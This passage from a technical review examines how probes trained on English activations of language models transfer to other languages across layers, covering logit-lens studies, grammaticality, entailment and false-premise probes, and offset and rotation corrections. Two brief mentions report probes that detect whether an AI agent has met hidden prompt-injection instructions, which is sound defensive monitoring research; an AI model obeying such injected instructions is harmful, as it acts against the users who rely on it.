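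The differences between these models may partly come from their vocabularies. Many Japanese words take several tokens, and Zhong and colleagues calculated a word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token word scores 0.125, while a one-token English word scores 0.5. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens and builds many Japanese characters from several of them, whereas LLM-jp has 96,867, so multiplying lowers the scores of Japanese words more in Llama-2 than in LLM-jp. The link between Chinese and Japanese is also less clear because some of their words overlap in writing. The researchers chose word pairs with different written forms, but the Chinese and Japanese words for "principle" (原则 and 原則) still share their first character, so an activation that predicts the Chinese word will also give the Japanese one some probability.

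In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) tracked the probabilities of words in 13 languages across 54 translation tasks. They compared Aya-23-8B, whose developers tried to balance its languages from the start, with Llama-3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 trained further on Chinese. Summed over the layers, the probabilities in Aya differed significantly from those in Llama for 8 of the 13 languages. When Aya translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output, though English still had the highest probability.

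This example is a poor test of a pivot, because English was the input language and could appear for that reason alone. Chinese dominated most layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2 in the same task, but there Chinese was the output language. Translation between two other languages, as in Wendler and colleagues' French-to-Chinese prompts, avoids both problems. Across all 54 tasks, the output language affected the probabilities of 12 of the 13 languages, while the input language affected those of only 7. One would expect this from a method based on next-word predictions.

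| Model | Main training languages | Languages under the lens before the output language takes over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B to 70B | English (89.7%) | English | Wendler and colleagues |
| Swallow, 13B | English, then mostly Japanese | English and Japanese | Zhong and colleagues |
| LLM-jp, 13B | English and Japanese equally | Japanese for Chinese output, English for French output | Zhong and colleagues |
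| Aya-23, 8B | 23 languages, balanced | Several, with English highest | Trinley and colleagues |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2, 7B | English, then Chinese | Chinese | Trinley and colleagues |

The lens tends to show the language the model has seen most, or a related one where there are two candidates. So it would be more accurate to say that middle layers work close to a dominant language. If so, Japanese-trained probes in LLM-jp should transfer better to Chinese than English-trained ones do.

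The dominant language may affect the content of a prediction as well as its wording. Zhong and colleagues prompted the models in Japanese for the month in which the Japanese school year begins. The correct answer is April, written with the character for "four". Llama-2's middle layers favoured "nine", which would make the answer September, when American schools start, and "four" appeared only in later layers. Swallow showed "nine" at a single layer and LLM-jp not at all. This is only one example, but it suggests that a middle layer could reflect associations from English text even when the question is about Japan.

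Studies of internal features give somewhat different results. A cross-layer transcoder is a trained substitute for a model's feed-forward blocks that splits their computation into many separate features, so researchers can trace which ones lead to a prediction. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) applies this method to models trained on different mixtures of languages. Even when 90% of the training data was English, predicting a content word involved clusters of middle-layer features common to all five languages tested. Predicting an English preposition, such as the one after "It was a piece", relied on language-specific clusters in every mixture.

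This supports Schut and colleagues' distinction between content words and function words with a method that doesn't depend on the output vocabulary. It doesn't show whether the shared space is neutral or English, since either kind would contain features that all the languages share.

### Which language is best for training a probe?

A test that uses probes directly is to change the training language. Let v(ℓ) be the unit vector along which language ℓ encodes some property at a middle layer. If other languages borrow the English encoding and add something of their own, then

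v(ℓ) = cos θ · v(English) + sin θ · r(ℓ)

where r(ℓ) is a unit vector perpendicular to the English direction and to the other languages' additions. The cosine between English and any other language is cos θ, and the cosine between two other languages is cos²θ. At θ = 45°, these are 0.71 and 0.50. An English-trained probe would therefore fit Thai better than a French-trained probe does, and the same would hold for every other test language.

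If all languages, including English, deviate by 45° from a neutral direction, then every pair has a cosine of 0.50, and English is no better than French as a training language.

However, English could also be the best training language under the neutral view if it deviates less than the other languages, perhaps because the model was trained on so much of it. If English doesn't deviate at all, the neutral direction is the English direction and the two views lead to the same predictions. Otherwise, three languages are enough to tell the views apart. If English is the pivot, the French–Thai cosine should equal the French–English cosine times the English–Thai cosine (0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50). If the centre is neutral, the French–Thai cosine should be larger than that product. In the example, the cosine is 0.50 and the product is 0.25.

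### Grammaticality probes by training language

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* includes a comparison of training languages. The English probe learned from 50,000 sentences of newspaper text and fiction and from damaged copies of them, made by inserting words, deleting words or shuffling a stretch of five. The researchers chose its layer on held-out English data of the same kind, which gave layer 10 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. They then tested it on sets of acceptable and unacceptable sentences in six other languages. For the same model, they also trained a probe on each of those six sets and tested it on the other five. The table gives the AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance:

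| Test language | English-trained probe | Best of the other probes | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.68 | 0.60 (Dutch) | 0.57 |
| Dutch | 0.59 | 0.58 (Swedish) | 0.54 |
| Italian | 0.59 | 0.59 (Swedish) | 0.53 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.56 (Japanese) | 0.52 |
| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.53 (Italian) | 0.52 |
| Chinese | 0.57 | 0.56 (Swedish) | 0.53 |

The English probe did at least as well as every other probe on every test language, averaging 0.60 against 0.53 for the others. According to the paper, this is consistent with an English-dominant space, in line with Wendler and colleagues, but may also be due to the larger amount of English in the training data.

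But the comparison changes the type of training data along with the language. The English probe was trained on a broad range of sentences with crude errors, while most of the others were trained on sets that linguists designed around particular constructions. The Swedish set is closer to the English training data, because it consists of ordinary sentences in which someone has deleted a word or swapped two neighbouring words. The English probe has its largest lead on the Swedish set, and the Swedish-trained probe transfers best of the six, averaging 0.56. Outside Swedish, the English probe beats the best alternative by only about 0.02 on average. So the type of error in the training data could explain much of English's apparent advantage.

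The comparison also leaves out same-language performance, so poor transfer from Italian, for instance, may only mean that the Italian probe is weak. The comparison by training language covers only the smallest model, so all the scores are close to chance. Differences between training languages would be easier to detect in Gemma-2-9B, where English-trained probes reached between 0.65 and 0.83 on the same six languages.

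A pivot effect is also surprising for grammar, because function words, unlike content words, mostly didn't pass through English in Schut and colleagues' tests of Llama and Aya. If grammatical errors don't either, the English probe's lead must have some other cause. A fairer experiment would create the same kinds of errors in the same number of sentences in each language, then repeat the comparison for grammaticality and for a property that depends on content words.

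Xiao and colleagues' false-premise probes transferred better from Khmer than to Khmer. This seems to be evidence against the view that middle layers work close to English, but the cosine between the English and Khmer directions can't explain the asymmetry, because it is the same whichever language supplies the training data. The relevant comparison is between probes trained on different languages and tested on the same one.

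Xiao and colleagues' eight-by-eight matrices contain those numbers for Qwen2.5. *Getting More from Less* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) classifies the earlier Qwen1.5 as not English-centric because a large part of its training data is Chinese as well as English. If Qwen2.5 has a similar mixture and its middle layers work close to the dominant language, that language could be either Chinese or English. Chinese-trained probes should then transfer to Thai, Lao and Khmer about as well as English-trained ones, and both should do better than probes trained on Malay or Vietnamese.

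## The view that there is no fixed middle window

According to this view, the layer where English-trained probes transfer best varies with the model, the property, the target language and the way researchers score transfer, so "the middle" is only a loose average of differing results. Languages may well share representations somewhere in every network, but the relative depth that works best for one model and property may not work for another.

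### Transfer peaks by relative depth

Two of the studies described earlier report the peak as a layer number. For maths difficulty, the table lists the preprint's value first and the published value second.

| Model | Layers | Property | Measure | Peak layer | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | Maths difficulty | Spearman | 15.67 / 15.73 | 0.49 / 0.49 | Civelli and colleagues |
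| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | Maths difficulty | Spearman | 9.07 / 9.16 | 0.32 / 0.33 | Civelli and colleagues |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | Maths difficulty | Spearman | 6.11 / 6.49 | 0.38 / 0.41 | Civelli and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Maths difficulty | Spearman | 8.59 / 13.02 | 0.24 / 0.36 | Civelli and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | False premises | Accuracy | 19 | 0.68 | Xiao and colleagues |

The peaks range from 0.24 to 0.68. In a 32-layer model, that is the distance from layer 8 to layer 22.

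The first four rows use the same problems, languages and measure, so apart from noise, the differences between them come from the models. As a share of depth, LLaMA-3.1-8B peaks 0.16 later than LLaMA-3.2-3B, which is four or five layers in the smaller model. The gap between the 3B and 1B models is only about one layer and could be noise. Civelli and colleagues conclude in their preprint that lower capacity moves the best transfer layer earlier in the network. The layer numbers do fall as the models shrink, from about 16 to 9 to 6, but as a share of depth, the smallest model peaks slightly later than the middle one.

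The two studies also compute the peak layer differently. Civelli and colleagues average the best layers across language pairs, while Xiao and colleagues average the scores at each layer and take the layer with the highest average. If half the pairs peaked at layer 6 and half at layer 20, the first method would give layer 13, where no pair peaks, while the second would give a layer near one of the two real peaks. This probably matters little for the difficulty probes, since the preprint describes their best layers as lying in a narrow band.

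### Why the two Qwen models differ

The peak is in the first 40% of the network in Qwen3-8B and more than two thirds of the way through in Qwen2.5-7B. The studies differ in model version, the property tested and the measure used, and any of these could explain the gap.

The choice of measure could affect where the peak appears, because offsets lower accuracy but not Spearman's correlation. If offsets lower accuracy most in the early layers, accuracy will peak at a later layer than the correlation does. When Xiao and colleagues corrected for offsets in their comparison of English, Thai and Chinese, accuracy rose from 53% to 76% at layer 4, but by only half a point, to 86.5%, at layer 18. Offsets therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gap between those layers. The remaining 11 points make a peak at layer 4 unlikely even with a measure that offsets don't affect. But they reported no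 values between layers 5 and 17, so their results can't rule out a peak between layers 7 and 10, where it would fall at the relative depth found for Qwen3-8B.

Which layers work could depend on the property, because some properties take more processing to work out. A model can't detect a false premise until it has recalled the relevant fact. Cues to a maths problem's difficulty, such as its symbols, are available from the first layers. Even same-language difficulty probes peak fairly early in Qwen3-8B, at a relative depth of 0.40 in the preprint and 0.55 in the published version, compared with 0.94 in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

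Results for a third property in Qwen3-8B also suggest that the layers where transfer works depend on what is being probed. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) covers probes that detect whether an AI agent has encountered malicious instructions hidden in the material it is working with. At layer 25 of 36, a relative depth of 0.69, the English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.940 on Chinese, close to the 0.976 of the Chinese-trained probe. Transfer may peak at another layer, but difficulty probes in the same model already transferred much less well by this depth. Offsets don't explain the contrast, since AUROC and Spearman's correlation both ignore them. Part of it may come from the languages, since the difficulty scores are averages over 21 languages, including Swahili and Telugu, which Qwen probably handles less well than Chinese.

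The model version could matter too. Both studies tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the difficulty probes peaked at a relative depth of 0.49 and the false-premise probes also peaked in the middle layers. Changing both the property and the measure made no obvious difference to where the probes peaked in that model. Perhaps the two Qwen versions organise their layers differently, or perhaps the property matters in Qwen models but not in LLaMA. To find out, researchers could run both sets of probes on both Qwen models and score them with both measures.

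### Twelve languages in Gemma 4 31B

The depth profile can also vary by language within one model. In *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, Said and Shock (2026) studied Gemma 4 31B, a 60-layer model from Google. They trained probes on English to detect whether a sentence is about a city, a language, a food or a landmark, then applied them to nine African languages and to Danish, Finnish and Quechua.

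Their corpus combines 37 sentence templates with 44 names, half African and half Western. Every template occurs with every name, even when the result is odd, such as couscous being "situated in a region with a distinctive physical environment", so the wording around a name is unrelated to its type. Gemini 3 Pro translated the 1,628 sentences. Said and Shock averaged the activations over all tokens and tested the probes on names that were not in the training data. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy, and always choosing the most common type in the full corpus would give 27%.

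The table shows transfer from English at three of the twelve layers they sampled. They number layers from 0. The last column is for a different property, explained below.

| Language | Layer 4 | Layer 19 | Layer 59 | Angle to English, Africa–West direction, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 54% | 71% | 32% | 26° |
| Swahili | 48% | 61% | 28% | 75° |
| Finnish | 34% | 55% | 26% | 42° |
| Amharic | 50% | 54% | 29% | 54° |
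| Quechua | 37% | 51% | 26% | 51° |
| Somali | 35% | 49% | 27% | 72° |
| Hausa | 41% | 44% | 29% | 69° |
| Zulu | 33% | 40% | 27% | 84° |
| Wolof | 31% | 38% | 26% | 50° |
| Songhai | 36% | 38% | 27% | 52° |
| Igbo | 32% | 33% | 26% | 69° |
| Yoruba | 29% | 26% | 27% | 76° |

By the last layer, transfer is close to chance in every language except Danish, where it is slightly better. Between layers 4 and 19, it rises by 21 points for Finnish and 17 for Danish, but by only 3 for Hausa, 2 for Songhai and 1 for Igbo. Yoruba stays near chance at all three depths. Small differences in the table mean little, because a single name that the probe gets wrong in every sentence lowers the score by 2.5 points. Even so, transfer seems to rise clearly towards the middle in only some of the languages.

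Yoruba's representations may have much in common with English ones despite its low scores. Said and Shock also used SVCCA, which finds the directions in two sets of activations that correlate best, even if those directions differ between the sets. At layer 19, Yoruba and Finnish both score 0.68, although the English probe gets 26% on Yoruba and 55% on Finnish. Activations for Yoruba sentences therefore correlate with those for their English versions about as well as Finnish ones do, but perhaps along directions that the English probe doesn't use. The best-correlated directions could also reflect which template a sentence follows, which wouldn't help a probe for entity type.

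A third measure, orthogonal Procrustes, scores how well a rotation maps one language's activations onto another's. By this measure, Quechua is the furthest from English of the twelve languages (0.50, against 0.60 for Yoruba), yet the English probe scores 51% on Quechua. So even at a single layer, how close a language is to English depends on the measure.

### A contrast that languages share least in the middle

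The angles in the table come from the second property, whether the name in the sentence is African or Western. In each language, Said and Shock took the difference of means between sentences with African names and sentences with Western names, and measured its angle to the English difference. The angles generally increase after the input and then decrease towards the output. Six of the African languages reach their largest angle at layer 24 (relative depth 0.40), and Quechua and Finnish reach theirs at layer 34 (0.57).

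The directions for this contrast therefore differ most between languages around the middle of the network. Swahili has the second-best transfer for entity type at layer 19, but its Africa–West direction is at 75° to the English one. Projecting onto the English direction would preserve only about a quarter of the distance between the Swahili means (cos 75° = 0.26). These results imply that a good layer for transferring one property can be a bad one for another.

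The angles near the input may be small because many names stay the same in translation when both languages use the Latin alphabet, and early activations depend heavily on the tokens. Subtracting the activations for Western names from those for African names would then give a similar vector in each language. Amharic fits this explanation because it has its own script and its vector remains relatively rotated from the English one even at the last layer.

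These directions also allow the three-language test from the previous section. If English were the pivot for this contrast, the cosine between two African languages would equal the product of their cosines with English. At layer 19, the angles in the table imply an average product of about 0.15, but the actual average cosine between African languages is 0.746. For pairs of one African language and one of the other three, the average product is 0.29 and the actual cosine is 0.345.

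So the African languages share a version of the contrast that is mostly absent from English, but they are about as similar to Danish, Finnish and Quechua as an English pivot would predict. A single neutral space doesn't explain this pattern either, because the African languages are much closer to one another than to the rest. Said and Shock call the pattern a regional semantic hub and limit the claim to this one contrast. Some of the similarity could come from translation errors that Gemini makes in several African languages, and no independent human check rules this out.

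The grouping also depends on depth. The average cosine between African languages is 0.815 at layer 14, falls to 0.453 at layer 34 and rises to 0.821 at layer 59. The gap between these pairs and the pairs with the other three languages is largest at layer 19 (0.40) and only about 0.05 from layer 29 to layer 39.

Not all of these results hold in Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model with 40 layers. Transfer for Finnish and Hausa peaks later than in Gemma, and the angles follow a different pattern across layers. Across the five African languages tested in both models, English probes transfer better in Aya than in Gemma at relative depths from 0.5 to 0.9. In Aya, African languages are clearly closer to one another than to Finnish only at layers 32 and 36, near the end of the network, whereas the largest gaps in Gemma are in the first half. Since Finnish was the only comparison language in Aya,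 this difference may partly reflect the choice of languages.

Said and Shock also steered Gemma at layer 24 with country directions built from English sentences. When they added the Nigeria direction, for example, the scoring attributed 89% of responses to Nigeria, compared with 8% for random directions. All the prompts were in English, so this doesn't show whether the directions work in other languages. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because the angle between the English Africa–West direction and the corresponding directions in six African languages is largest at layer 24.

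### Entailment probes in Olmo and Tiny Aya

If shared representations come from multilingual training, probes should transfer better in a multilingual model than in one trained almost entirely on English. In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) compared one model of each kind. Olmo 3 7B has 32 layers and was trained on text filtered to remove languages other than English. Tiny Aya Global has 36 layers and 3.35 billion parameters, and was trained on many languages, including all four in the comparison.

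The task was to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, if a woman is wearing an Egyptian hat on her head, it follows that she is wearing an Egyptian headdress. Ramos Fernandez trained probes on 4,439 sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Dutch or Japanese and tested them on 4,906 other pairs, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. He scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. Always giving the most common answer scores about 0.25.

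Same-language probes at the last layer scored between 0.82 and 0.90 in both models, so the information is readable in all four languages. In Olmo, direct transfer was worst in the first third of the network, where some probes did no better than the baseline, and best overall in the middle third. English- and Japanese-trained probes got worse in the last third, while Spanish- and Dutch-trained probes did about as well there as in the middle.

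Japanese-trained probes worked well on the other languages in the middle layers, but probes trained on the other languages did badly on Japanese at every depth. Annotators relabelled the Japanese pairs, and 13.4% of the labels differ from the English ones, but this can't explain scores that low, since a probe that reproduced the English labels perfectly would still get 86.6% of the Japanese pairs right.

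Tiny Aya's scores jumped up and down from layer to layer with no clear pattern. They were often below the baseline and lower overall than Olmo's. So Tiny Aya did worse on direct transfer, though one would expect the opposite from its multilingual training.

But Ramos Fernandez also compared the weights of probes trained separately in each language. In both models, their cosine similarity rose smoothly from the early layers to a peak in the middle, then fell slightly towards the end. The peak was 0.7 to 0.8 between English, Spanish and Dutch, and around 0.6 for pairs that included Japanese. In Tiny Aya, the similarity between probe weights therefore peaks in the middle layers, even though another measure of the same activations shows no clear pattern.

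Offsets could explain this, since they can sharply lower F1 without changing the direction of the weights. Consistent with that, brief retraining on the target language improved the scores considerably but hardly changed the weights. Ramos Fernandez notes that the similarity may also be partly due to the data, because all four probes were trained on translations of the same sentences.

He averaged the transfer scores over groups of 10 to 12 layers, which smooths out some noise but shows only that Olmo's peak lies between relative depths of about 0.34 and 0.66.

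### Languages without a peak

Some languages may have no good layer. Li and colleagues ran their same-language tests on statements about cities in 16 languages. In English, French and other languages with plenty of training text, accuracy rose with depth and peaked at around layer 11. Their models have between 18 and 32 layers, so layer 11 is at a relative depth of 0.34 to 0.61, depending on the model. In languages with little training text, accuracy stayed roughly flat or rose only slightly.

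The languages in which probe accuracy stays uselessly low at every layer vary by model. At the last layer of Qwen-7B, same-language probes scored 50% in Hindi, 44% in Burmese and 39% in Tamil. In Gemma-7B, they scored 76%, 81% and 70%, though only 54% in Oriya. The same language could therefore have a transfer peak in one model and none in another.

Some of these scores are too low to be chance. With about 300 test statements, random guessing should score within 6 points of 50%, but the probe scored 33% on Burmese in the smallest Qwen model. This could happen if each city appears in one true and one false statement, with one in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe that detects the city but not whether the statement is true would then give the test statement the label of its training partner, which is always wrong. A flat curve at 40% may therefore reflect how the test was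 built as well as the model's weak Burmese.

The cosine similarity between Li and colleagues' English probes and their probes for other languages shows a similar split by depth. For languages with plenty of training text, it often peaked in the middle layers and then fell slightly, while for the others it had no clear peak. The middle peak may depend on how well a model has learned the language.

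The set of layers that work can differ from language to language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) examines which intermediate layers of LLaMA-3 give the best-calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The sets of good layers overlapped for the western European languages and also for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but much less between English and Indian or African languages. This result concerns confidence rather than transferred probes, but it suggests that a layer that works well in English may not be the best one in Hindi.

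### Larger models

The shared layers may also change with model size. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, tested Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes on multiple-choice questions in many languages. They used the logit lens at every fourth layer to compare the probabilities of the answer options in the question's language and in English translation.

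In the middle layers, the smaller models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B and Qwen 3B) gave the English options higher probability. The larger models tended to give higher probability to the options in the question's own language in those layers, and Gemma 27B did so from layer 22 onwards, about halfway through the network.

Lim and colleagues also plotted the activations for 50 reading questions in different languages. In the 42-layer Gemma 9B, the activations for most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38, or relative depths of 0.43 to 0.90. Yoruba was among the last to overlap with the others, and did so only partly. In the 46-layer Gemma 27B, the languages overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26 (0.30 to 0.57), and then separated into clusters by language. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately for each language.

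If probe transfer followed the same pattern, the best layers in larger models would be fewer and earlier. However, these plots show only the directions in which the activations vary most, and an offset between two languages would separate them in the plot without affecting the direction that a probe uses. Transfer doesn't seem to depend on size in this way, since Xiao and colleagues' probes had a similar profile in small and large Qwen2.5 models. Transfer peaks late in Qwen2.5-7B, which is one of the models that Lim and colleagues found to favour the question's own language, so a model can apparently move away from English words without losing the directions that English probes use.

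### The reply that transfer still falls at both ends

A defender of the middle window could accept all these differences and still point out that in most profiles, transfer is poor in the first layers, improves and then declines. This pattern holds for the false-premise and difficulty probes, for entity type in most of the languages tested in Gemma, and for English-trained entailment probes in Olmo.

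Separately trained models show a similar pattern. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, the rotation between the English and French models worked best at layer 8 of 13, and one between English and Russian models worked best at layer 6. A middle peak can therefore arise without multilingual training, perhaps because middle layers represent content more abstractly than the layers nearest the words. The matching was worse at the first and last layers, but it worked at every layer.

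The weakness of this reply is that any curve with a single peak falls on both sides of it, whether the peak is at 0.25 or 0.70. It is also not very surprising that none of the five peaks in the first table lies near an end. If the peaks were independent and equally likely at every depth, all five would fall between 0.2 and 0.8 about 8% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that 8% suggests, because four of the peaks come from the same maths problems.

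The drop in performance in the last layers also has exceptions. Spanish- and Dutch-trained probes in Olmo kept their performance in the last third of the layers. In Qwen3-8B, a prompt-injection probe trained on English and Chinese together performed best at layer 34 of 36, with an AUROC of 0.972 on English and 0.981 on Chinese. So a direction that works for both languages exists near the end of that network, though training on English alone might not find it.

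A window that included all five peaks would run from 0.24 to 0.68 and cover 44% of the network. In Gemma 4 31B, that is 26 layers, including layers 24 and 34, where the Africa–West directions of eight languages are furthest from the English one.

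## Why English-trained probes fail in the first and last layers

An English-trained probe can fail on another language for at least four reasons. First, the property may not be readable at that layer in any language. Second and third, it may be readable in both languages, but with an offset or a rotation between them, as in the two-coordinate example in the first section. Fourth, in the last layers, the activations may mainly encode the next word, which differs between output languages. This fourth cause would also show up as an offset or a rotation, but unlike the others, it implies that transfer should depend on the language of the answer as well as that of the question.

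At a layer where the English probe does badly, each cause should leave different signs:

| Cause | Probe trained in the target language | English probe after removing the offset | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property not yet readable | Fails | Fails | English probe also fails on English |
| Offset | Works | Works | AUROC is high even without the correction |
| Rotation | Works | Still does badly | A linear map fitted on translated pairs restores the scores |
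| Output words | Works | Depends on the words | Transfer changes with the language of the answer |

### Whether the property is readable yet

The obvious way to test whether a layer lacks the relevant information is to train a probe in the target language, but that probe can score well by using incidental cues. In the English entailment data that Ramos Fernandez used, the two sentences share 61% of their distinct words when one follows from the other, and 36% when they are unrelated. A probe that detected only this overlap would do better than guessing.

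Ramos Fernandez added a control task to guard against such cues. He randomly assigned one of the three answers to each noun, labeled each sentence pair according to its first noun, and trained a second set of probes to predict these labels. Selectivity is the entailment probe's F1 minus the control probe's F1. In both Olmo and Tiny Aya, it is negative in the early layers (about −0.2 at the start in Olmo) and becomes positive only at around layers 10 to 12, or a relative depth of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. For a second type of probe, based on class means, selectivity crosses zero at layers 11 to 13.

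These layers almost exactly match the early third of each network, where he found the worst transfer. He concludes that early probes transfer badly because the models barely encode entailment there. That is probably part of the reason, but negative selectivity is weaker evidence for it than it looks. It shows that the first noun is easier to read than the entailment relation, and early activations contain a lot of information about particular words. The entailment probes' scores already rise sharply within the early layers. Selectivity in later layers also depends on how easy the nouns are to read. At the last layer of Olmo, the English entailment probe scores 0.90 and its selectivity is 0.26, so the control probe still scores 0.64.

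A property can also be unreadable in only some languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* tested probes for subject–verb agreement at the middle layer of XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model. Probes trained and tested in the same language reached 90% accuracy in Finnish and 73% on average, but only 50% in Arabic, 49% in Turkish, 43% in Urdu and 38% in Hindi. Of the 272 transfer scores between the 17 languages, 64 come from probes trained on one of these four languages. Those 64 scores can't be used to judge whether languages share a representation, because the probes failed even in the language they were trained on.

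A shortage of training examples doesn't explain the failures, since sixteen of the languages had 180 training pairs each and Basque reached 76% with only 163. The paper leaves open whether the model saw too little text in the four languages, splits their words into awkward tokens, or encodes their agreement differently. Another layer might also have worked. Because these failures occur in the middle of the network, the check for absence is needed at every layer and in every language.

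In the lowest layers of Qwen2.5-7B, false-premise probes tested in the language they were trained on already did much better than probes transferred to another language, so a lack of information about false premises in those layers can't explain why the transferred probes fail there.

### Removing the offset

Xiao and colleagues corrected for offsets with what they call mean shifting, which adds the difference between the two languages' mean activations to every test activation. They computed the means either from about 480 translated question pairs or from about 7,000 questions per language, which came from a different dataset and were written separately in each language. They report accuracies for four layers, averaged over transfer between English, Thai and Chinese.

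| Layer (of 28) | Relative depth | No correction | Means from translated questions | Means from other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 53.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 66.3% | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| 17 | 0.61 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| 18 | 0.64 | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.6% |

The gain is 22 points at layer 4 and 13 at layer 5, but about 1 point or less at layers 17 and 18. An offset is therefore the largest single cause of the early failure in this model. The English probe at layer 4 had found a usable direction, but its threshold was wrong for the other languages. Using means from unrelated questions gave most of the same gain, so the offset seems to come from the language, or from the way its questions are written, rather than from the content of these questions.

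Punctuation could explain part of the failure in the first layers. A probe that reads the last token of a question will often read the question mark, but Chinese has its own question mark character and Thai often uses none. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) found this effect with prompts that all end in "The answer is:". In Llama-2-7B, the colon is usually a separate token, and activations in different languages are similar from the earliest layers, except in Japanese and Chinese, which have their own colon characters. In BLOOM, the colon often merges with the word before it, and early similarity is low. Ending every text with the same neutral token would show how much of the early offset is due to punctuation.

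By the middle layers, most of the offset has gone. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, trace this to particular neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation α, so the block's output is a sum:

f = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Each neuron's score is how much its term αv moves an activation towards the average of the English and target-language activations at that layer. The 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in Llama-3-8B, 0.2% of the total, are mostly in the first and middle layers. With these neurons switched off, translations were hardly more similar to each other than unrelated sentences were, at least for Japanese and Korean. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

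The model also became worse at answering questions. On questions it had previously answered at least partly correctly, its F1 score (the word overlap between its answer and the correct one) fell by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, but only by 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. If the neurons bring distant languages closer to English, scores should have fallen most in Japanese and Korean, which start furthest away. Perhaps these two languages depend on many more neurons than the thousand that Tezuka and Inoue removed, or the model answers Korean questions partly without moving them into the shared space.

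### What a linear map can show about rotation

Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap that remains after mean shifting to differences in the orientation and scale of the activations. To correct for these, they fitted a linear map on translated questions, as described in the first section. If H(E) and H(T) hold the activations of the training questions in English and Thai, one question per row, the map is the matrix A that minimises

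‖H(E) − H(T)A‖²

This correction, which they call linear projection, recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude from this that the map captures geometric relationships between languages.

But this test has trouble failing. The English probe gives a mapped Thai activation h the score hA · w + b, which is the same as h · (Aw) + b. The vector Aw is what one would get by fitting a Thai probe to minimise

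‖H(E)w − H(T)β‖²

over all weight vectors β. Here H(E)w contains the English probe's scores for its own training questions (apart from the constant b). Mapping Thai into English is therefore equivalent to training a new Thai probe to reproduce those scores. Since the English probe learned from the labels of the same questions, its scores will be close to the labels. The procedure would work well even if Thai and English encoded false premises along unrelated directions, as long as each encoding was readable.

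So the map's success mostly confirms that the property is readable in the target language. But its advantage over mean shifting shows that the two languages' best directions differ. A stricter test would allow only rotations, or fit the map on translated texts unrelated to the probe's training questions.

When Xiao and colleagues mapped other languages onto Khmer, Khmer-trained probes did better on those languages than on Khmer itself. They suggest that the mapping removes noise, and they report that it reduces the number of dimensions needed for 95% of the variance in English from 116 to 87. A simpler explanation could be that, by the same algebra, the mapped probe is an English probe fitted to the Khmer probe's scores, and it does better because false premises are easier to detect in English activations.

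### Retraining the probe for two passes

To see how much the probes had to change, Ramos Fernandez left the activations unchanged and continued training each transferred entailment probe on the target language for two passes through the data. Scores improved substantially, especially in Tiny Aya. In the middle and late layers of Olmo, probes transferred between English, Spanish and Dutch reached high scores. Early layers still scored lower, and Japanese remained harder than the other languages.

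Retraining hardly changed the probes. The cosine between each retrained probe and its original was at least 0.998, and mostly above 0.999. The retrained probes also did almost as well as the originals on the language the originals were trained on. Ramos Fernandez takes this as a sign that English, Spanish and Dutch store entailment in similar ways.

New intercepts alone could account for the improvement. A probe with three possible answers has a weight vector and an intercept for each. An offset shifts each answer's score by an amount that is the same for every text, so changing the three intercepts would correct it without changing the weights. Ramos Fernandez doesn't report a test in which only the intercepts change, so the thesis doesn't directly show whether new intercepts are enough.

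A small change in the weights can do the same job as a new intercept. A cosine of 0.998 allows a weight vector to turn by 3.6 degrees, which gives it a new component about 0.063 times its length. Suppose that the vector has length 1 and that the average activation in the target language has length 20. Turning towards that average adds up to

0.063 × 20 ≈ 1.3

to the score of every text. In the example in the first section, the true and false groups were only 1 away from the threshold.

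Brief training is likely to make this change. Each gradient descent step moves the intercept in proportion to the average error, and the weights in proportion to the error times the activation. If all texts share an average activation of length 20, the change in the weights shifts their scores about 20² = 400 times as much as the change in the intercept does. So the intercepts may hardly have moved, even if the improvement came entirely from a shift in the scores.

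Turning the probe by 3.6 degrees does little to correct a rotation. If the target language encodes entailment at 45 degrees to English, the English probe keeps 71% of the distance between the groups, and the turn raises this to only 75%. A small turn could help more if activations in the target language vary enormously along some direction, because even a tiny weight on that direction adds a lot of noise, which a tiny change can remove. An offset is still the most likely explanation for most of the improvement, and training the intercepts with the weights frozen would be a simple check.

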